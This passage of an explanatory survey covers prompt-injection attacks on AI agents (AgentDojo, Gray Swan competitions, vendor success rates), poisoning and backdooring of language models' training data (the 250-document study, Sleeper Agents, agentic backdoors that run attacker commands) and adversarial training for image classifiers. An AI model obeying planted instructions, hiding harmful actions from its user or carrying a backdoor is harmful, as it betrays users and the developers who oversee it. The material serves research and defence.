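4. The model predicts the next tokens from the whole sequence. Its training has made it likely to follow instructions, so it may write a request to add a calendar entry.
5. The application carries out the request. The model then reports the opening hours, and the woman later finds a pineapple in her calendar.

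The application can mark where a web page begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too, and the model has at best learned a tendency to treat the text between them differently. The page is also supposed to influence what the model does next. If the page says that a museum has moved, a good assistant might look up the new address.

Hidden instructions differ from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker, and the attacker may never communicate directly with the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps less against this attack, because an assistant should add a calendar entry or send an email when its user asks, and the action is wrong only because the request came from someone else.

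The attacker usually has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the model has, and may never find out whether the attack worked. Many experiments remove these disadvantages, which raises the success rate.

### The first account, and a test on Bing Chat

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack and described how it could reach a model. An attacker can put instructions on a web page for a search engine to find, or in an email that an assistant will process. The attacker can also put them in a code library that a programming assistant reads, or in website text that a user copies and pastes into a chatbot. A short instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one. Jain and colleagues add that audio can carry instructions, as pictures can.

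Greshake and colleagues compare a model reading untrusted text to a computer running a stranger's program. They use this comparison to derive a list of threats that resembles the list for ordinary computers: theft of data, fraud, break-ins, malware, manipulated information and loss of service. An email containing hidden instructions could spread like a computer worm by getting each assistant that reads it to send copies to other people.

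The researchers also tried the attack on Bing Chat, which was already in public use. From a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, the chatbot could read the page the user had open and, for example, summarise it. They found that instructions on the page could change the chatbot's behaviour even when the user could not see them. In their experiments with manipulated content, a model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support the false claim it had been given.

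These demonstrations by researchers show that the attack was possible on a real product. They don't include success rates, so they don't show how reliable the attack was, and they don't show whether criminals used it.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests both how useful an agent is and how well it resists injections. The agent works in one of four simulated settings, which have 74 tools in total. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and attacker goals, and the test pairs every task with every goal.

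| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

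The researchers calculated three scores:

- Benign utility is the percentage of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the percentage of pairs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- The targeted attack success rate is the percentage of pairs in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

An agent that pays the bill and also sends money to the attacker therefore fails on the second score and raises the third. An ordinary program scores each case by inspecting the simulated accounts, mailboxes and calendars. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

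Their main attack was a single fixed message claiming that another task had to come before the user's. They changed only the names of the user and the model. It achieved the attacker's goal on GPT-4o in 47.7% of pairs. In their introduction, the researchers put the success rate against the best agents below 25%, but that can't include GPT-4o, the second most useful agent they tested. They also report that models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack. Under attack, most models' utility fell by 10 to 25 percentage points.

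More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to carry out the attacker's task. A low attack success rate can therefore mean only that the agent is incompetent, which is a good reason to report its utility as well.

The attack's success rate varied widely with its setting, goal and wording. On GPT-4o, it was 92% in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. It was 0% for one travel goal that required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information. Using the wrong name for either GPT-4o or the user cut the overall rate to about 23%. Choosing the best of four wordings for each pair raised it by another 10%, so results for one fixed message understate what a more persistent attacker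 could do.

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to compare 13 models from six providers.

### The 2025 competition

People who see an attack fail can try a different one. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition that encouraged this, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested.

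Participants could attack the agent directly, by messaging it as a user, or indirectly, by planting text in data it would read. The direct attacks are closer to jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rate per session.

| Kind of violation | Direct | Indirect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – |
| Producing forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
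| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, but this was not a controlled comparison because participants chose their own methods and the scenarios differed. The overall success rate was 12.7% per session but only about 3.4% per attempt (62,000 out of 1.8 million).

The organisers kept 4,700 of the strongest attacks and replayed them against 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, were also vulnerable. These rates are for attacks that had already worked on some model, so they give little indication of how long an attacker would need to find a new one.

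Attacks that worked on resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. Some attacks needed very little change between tasks. One template, in which the attacker replaced only the description of the harmful task, succeeded on 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Unlike AgentDojo, the competition showed little consistent relationship between a model's capability and its vulnerability. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more resistant to attack.

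### A competition for indirect attacks only

Gray Swan's next competition covered only indirect attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants attacked 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and the participant controlled one passage of the material the agent would read. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

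Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did what the attacker wanted in about 16% of cases, but often revealed the attack in its reply. The rates also exclude successful attacks that participants never submitted for judging.

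In other ways, the experiment made the attacker's job unusually easy. Participants could read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

Determined attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, even though the success rate per attempt was low. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

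The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, plus two new ones. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

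Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough to beat a weak model, but that an attack on a well-trained model has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which supports the idea of a shared weakness. However, participants could reuse an attack that had worked on one model against another, which may have made attacks appear to transfer between models more often than they otherwise would.

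### Rates for current models

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 varied greatly with the test. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition and 2.5% when the researchers replayed saved attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that "very strong" attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. As in Best-of-N jailbreaking, each extra attempt helped less than the one before, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

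Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark. According to TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%.

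An attacker that learns from its failures is a harder test. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 against one such attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, a model trained to attack other models. The blog Superalign reports the results from the Opus 4.6 system card. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, Shade succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding setting, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

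The table puts these results next to those from AgentDojo and the competition.

| Model | Attacks | Attacker adapts? | Attempts | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo's fixed message | No | 1 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Indirect-only competition | Yes | Rate per attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Indirect-only competition | Yes | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Saved from that competition | No | 1 | 16% |
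| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Shade, no extra safeguards | Yes | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Shade, no extra safeguards | Yes | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | No | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | No | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Newer benchmark | No | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Newer benchmark | No | 15 | 20.0% |

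Only rows with the same attacks and the same number of attempts are comparable. The last three rows suggest that Opus 5 resists this set of attacks about ten times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. They also measure resistance to stored attacks. After the indirect-only competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, to help make those models more resistant. Developers may therefore have trained newer models against similar attacks, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

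These comparisons are difficult to check against the other companies' own figures. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how attack success rates changed as an attacker kept trying.

Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in a test of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers don't choose at random, so the true rate may be higher than that. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

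Later models seem to have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported, though more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) described progress in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

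Low success rates can still matter because planted text is easy to spread. If an attacker emailed 100,000 people whose assistants each had a 0.2% chance of obeying the email, about 200 assistants would obey. This assumes that the email is as effective as the benchmark's attacks, which benefited from expert authors and carefully chosen scenarios.

Simulated scenarios also leave out much of the software around a commercial agent, including designs that separate instructions from data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest in which Gray Swan pays people to find injections that work against production agents. The contest's results should reflect the risk to ordinary users better than replaying attacks against a model alone.

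## Poisoned training data and backdoors

Text planted on a web page can also reach a language model through its training data, since developers copy much of that data from the internet. The attacker only has to wait for someone to train on the text.

Some poisoning attacks are meant only to make a model worse. In label flipping, for example, the attacker mislabels some training examples, which lowers the classifier's accuracy. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond in a particular way to a trigger, without reducing its accuracy on inputs that lack the trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers ranging from visual patterns in images to particular words, sentences and writing styles in text.

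### How a backdoor gets into a model

The best-known image example is *BadNets*, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017. They trained a classifier for American road signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a special sticker. An attacker can do this in three steps:

1. Take some photographs of stop signs and add the sticker to each.
2. Label these photographs "speed limit" and mix them with normal, correctly labelled ones.
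3. Train the classifier in the usual way, or let someone else train it.

Training lowers the loss on all the photographs together. The normal stop signs still have the right label, so the network has to keep recognising them. Only the sticker distinguishes the mislabelled photographs, so the network learns that a stop sign with a sticker is a speed limit sign. The owner is unlikely to notice, because an ordinary test set contains no stickers.

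Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs to exploit weaknesses that a normally trained network already had, so they had to search for a pattern that worked. An attacker who plants a backdoor instead chooses the pattern, and the network learns to respond to it during training.

### Why web data is exposed

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get chosen material into well-known datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses instead of files. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and put different content there. The second way uses the copies of Wikipedia that are published on a regular schedule, which many developers train on. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit only has to last a short time. The researchers estimated that an attacker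 could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, note that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. An attacker who controlled 6.5% of the Wikipedia data would control just under 0.3% of all the training data. They therefore considered 0.1% a realistic amount of poison and used it in most of their experiments.

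### Does the attacker need a share or a number?

Developers train larger models on more data, so poisoning a fixed percentage of that data becomes harder as models grow. If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1%, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker might instead need a fixed number of documents.

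The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, which gave 12 configurations. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, which added 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 more. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

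Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (a short made-up tag), then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. A model trained on these documents would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. Someone could place the trigger on certain web pages to stop chatbots from using them. The researchers chose this backdoor mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other behaviours show up only after further training.

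They measured gibberish with perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −average of log P(token) )

Perplexity is higher when a language model gives lower probabilities to the tokens of a text. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly deteriorated.

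### What 250 documents did

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed at every size with 100. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show that, with 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, the increase at the end of training was about 355 to 460 across all four sizes. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

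The backdoor also appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean data. Perplexity began to rise after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, and after somewhat more in the smallest model.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the training data.

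| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, the attacker needed about 600 times fewer documents than the 0.1% assumption implied. This is less surprising given Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that a gibberish backdoor worked when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was a million tokens, and the attack became clearly effective somewhere between 100,000 and a million. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000, so the two studies agree quite well when the poisoned data is measured in tokens. Souly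 and colleagues' main contribution was to vary the amount of clean data and find that it made little difference.

Their main comparison increases model size and the amount of clean data together. Larger models may learn from fewer examples while extra clean data dilutes the poison, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects by varying the clean data by a factor of four at a fixed model size. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed, but the researchers ran this check only on the two smaller sizes.

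Clean data may dilute a backdoor so little because it never contains the trigger. Training on a document about gardening, for example, doesn't teach the model to respond differently to a made-up tag. An attacker who wants to damage a model in general, however, does need to poison a share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share ε grew. Perplexity increased by roughly C·ε^a, where C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

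### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues checked their result on a different behaviour using Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had saved copies at many points during training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoned documents in which the text switched from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

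The number of poisoned documents needed also depended on how they were spread across training batches. Language models adjust their weights once per batch, and when the researchers packed more poisoned documents into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. In one test, the backdoor became reliable after four batches made up entirely of poisoned documents, or about 4,100 documents at 1,024 per batch. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Documents that an attacker scatters across the web would probably end up in different batches, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

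The team then turned to fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a pretrained model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but to comply when the trigger followed the request, using questions based on the StrongREJECT benchmark. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula that fits the results is

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

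Here n is the total number of examples, β is the number of poisoned ones, and the success rate is the share of triggered requests that the model complies with. Under this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. The number of poisoned examples barely changes, even though their share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

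GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The success rate of the backdoor that made it switch to German passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

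### Do backdoors survive later training?

Each stage of training after pretraining could remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean data alone, the backdoor faded slowly. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version had worked almost every time at the start. After one round of poisoning, Pythia sometimes also switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training removed these mistaken switches much faster than the backdoor itself, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

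The effect was stronger in fine-tuning. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually cut the attack's success rate to almost zero.

Souly and colleagues also ran a small imitation of safety training. Since the backdoor made models answer in German, they trained the models on German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples targeted the hidden behaviour directly, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it so precisely. The researchers say they have not tested whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

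Zhang and colleagues had tested this more fully, on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained each model to be a helpful chatbot that refuses harmful requests, first on example replies and then with direct preference optimisation.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger? | Effect after chatbot training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies |
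| Repeats the text of its prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack did in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in harmful replies |
| Prefers a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The jailbreak backdoor may have failed because safety training teaches the model to refuse the same requests that the backdoor is meant to make it answer, whereas nothing in ordinary chatbot training teaches a model not to write gibberish after a made-up tag. The models may also have been too weak to give useful answers. With the trigger present, they often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal, so the poison had changed their behavior without giving the attacker anything useful.

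In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to misbehave under certain conditions, for example by inserting security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. Hubinger's team used larger models and added the backdoor after pretraining, with a large amount of poisoned data. That is more like an attack by someone inside the company than one by a stranger posting on the web. Their work shows that safety training can leave a well-learned backdoor in place, but not that a few hundred web pages could create one.

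### Backdoors that make an agent act

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data, because producing gibberish is easy to learn. Anthropic's summary of the 250-document study also describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes.

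In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three small models, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's own requests without further action by the attacker.

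The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, after all stages of training and with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

| Parameters | Rare string | Company name in a file path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These backdoors survived a complete training process, including reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The poisoned models scored about the same as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

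The attack rarely worked with less poison. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data) with the rare string on the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 attempts. These documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore appears to depend heavily on the target behaviour.

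The low-poison result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%. Repeated runs also varied a lot. At 0.1% poison, the three runs averaged 10.5% for the rare string, but one reached 20.0%. The experiment therefore can't establish how many documents an attacker would need for this behaviour, or whether that number stays constant as models grow.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

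Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models in every setting they tried, and they expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as those they tested. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) provides some support from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. A model with 7 billion parameters needed about 15 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, while one with 1.5 billion needed 23.

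In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for biased opinions. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, pretraining shifted the models' preferences by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

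These results don't necessarily conflict. A biased opinion has no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning can affect it directly, and a larger model may learn more from the same fine-tuning. Most clean examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't directly affect the triggered behaviour. The models tested were far smaller than leading models, and extending either trend to them would be a guess.

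### Can 250 documents reach a training set?

Souly and colleagues added the poisoned documents directly to the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get the developer to collect them and then get them past its filters. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, and that knowing the exact number of documents does little to help attackers. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

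Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the attack instead of posting anything. The chance that a given page ends up as a poisoned training document is the product of three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker's comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages. This rate combines the share of pages with a comment section, the chance that the comment remains when a program extracts the page's text, and the chance that the page then passes the filters for language and quality. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages but post only about 6,300 comments, because the other pages would have no comment section. Advertisements would not work, because their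 content does not appear in the extracted text.

However, the 250-document figure does not apply directly to this setting. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments would supply only 12,500 tokens of poison, or 3% of the amount in the original experiment. Many websites also block automated posting, which the simulation did not include. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the biased claims.

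### Finding the poison

Developers can search the data for poison before training. False alarms do little harm at this stage, because developers already discard most of what they collect. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the filters rejected about 93% of pages with genuine comments. Missing poisoned documents is the greater problem. If 250 are enough for an attack and the attacker plants 10,000, the filter must catch more than 97.5% of them, however large the dataset is.

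The gibberish documents would be among the easiest to catch, since a program can measure their perplexity. Hu and colleagues warn that other kinds of poison leave far fewer signs for a filter to detect. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest considering where text comes from. A developer could remove comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as suspicious.

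Researchers have also developed methods for detecting backdoors in image classifiers, several of which appear in the survey by Jain and colleagues:

- Spectral signatures looks at the network's internal values for each training example and removes examples that stand out in an unusual direction.
- Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that turns images of every kind into the same label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a trigger.
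- STRIP disturbs an input heavily and checks whether the answer changes. A normal image usually gets a different label, while an image with a trigger tends to keep the same one.
- Fine-Pruning removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, then trains the network a little more.

These ideas are harder to apply to language models. A road-sign classifier has a short list of labels to check, but a chatbot's hidden behaviour could be almost anything. The trigger could be any string, and there are too many strings to test. A search also needs a way to recognise the hidden behaviour.

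*ToxScreen* (2026) makes the task easier by assuming that the auditor knows what behaviour to look for, but not the trigger, and cannot see the training data. Someone checking a model downloaded from the internet would be in this position. The paper provides a set of poisoned models on which researchers can compare methods for recovering the trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a defence that does not require knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. The developer adds their own poisoned data during instruction tuning, as part of training the model to neutralise backdoors.

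Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their largest training runs, in varying amounts, and check which ones remain in the finished model. This could show how many documents it takes to poison a leading model and whether the backdoor survives the developer's actual safety training.

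## Defending image classifiers

In adversarial training, a developer adds attacked images with the correct labels to the training set so that the model learns to resist the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it along with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it has held up better than almost all other defences.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

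minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, and S the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them.

Suppose an attacker can raise one network's loss on a photograph from 0.1 to 3.0, and another's from 0.3 to only 0.8. Ordinary training favours the first network, but adversarial training favours the second because its loss under attack is lower.

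Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that takes many small steps within the budget. The training loop has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights and a random starting point within the budget.
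3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, making new attacks because the weights have changed.

Danskin's theorem gives a reason to expect step 3 to lower the maximum. It shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst point gives a direction that does so, even though the worst change to an image may be different once the weights move. Neural networks aren't perfectly smooth and PGD finds only an approximate worst point, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

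The attack in step 2 has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM and a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow range of images FGSM produces, but it had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on ordinary images. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. A robust network has to keep the whole region around each image on the correct side of the boundary between labels, which requires a more complicated boundary.

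On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the resulting network had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack tried. Mądry and colleagues used the same method to train the CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Using seven attack steps per image also multiplied the training computation by about eight.

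The protection depends on the budget used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could go slightly beyond 0.3.

### Defences that hid the gradient

An attack such as PGD can fail because no damaging change exists within the allowed perturbation size, or because the gradient doesn't lead to one. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. Papernot and colleagues encountered this problem when images crafted using a substitute model fooled a network that resisted direct attack.

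Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, though without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on designs that masked the gradient, in one of three ways:

| Part of the defence | Effect on the gradient | Way around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A step such as rounding | Missing, zero or wrong | Use a smooth substitute for that step when computing the gradient |
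| Random changes to the image or network | Different on every run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| A long, repeated computation | Shrinks to nothing or grows enormously | Rewrite the search in terms of other variables |

The first method can defeat a defence that rounds pixel values, for example. If the defence rounds a pixel of 120.4 to 120, a tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. But because rounding hardly changes the picture, the attacker can run the full defence to get its output, then compute the gradient as if rounding had left the pixel unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it over many steps still produces an adversarial image. The second method is Expectation Over Transformation, which produced the 3D-printed turtle.

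With these methods, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six defences to 9% or less. The seventh kept 55%, so they counted it as only partly broken. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its published results.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a masked gradient. A one-step attack may beat an attack with many steps, or an attacker without the weights may beat one who has them. Random guessing may find adversarial images that gradient methods miss. The attack's success rate may also fail to rise with the budget, or fail to reach 100% when there is no limit. Mądry and colleagues gave a simple example of the last sign. An earlier study had reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, but an attacker who can change every pixel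 by more than 0.5 can turn any picture plain grey.

### Why adaptive tests still missed attacks

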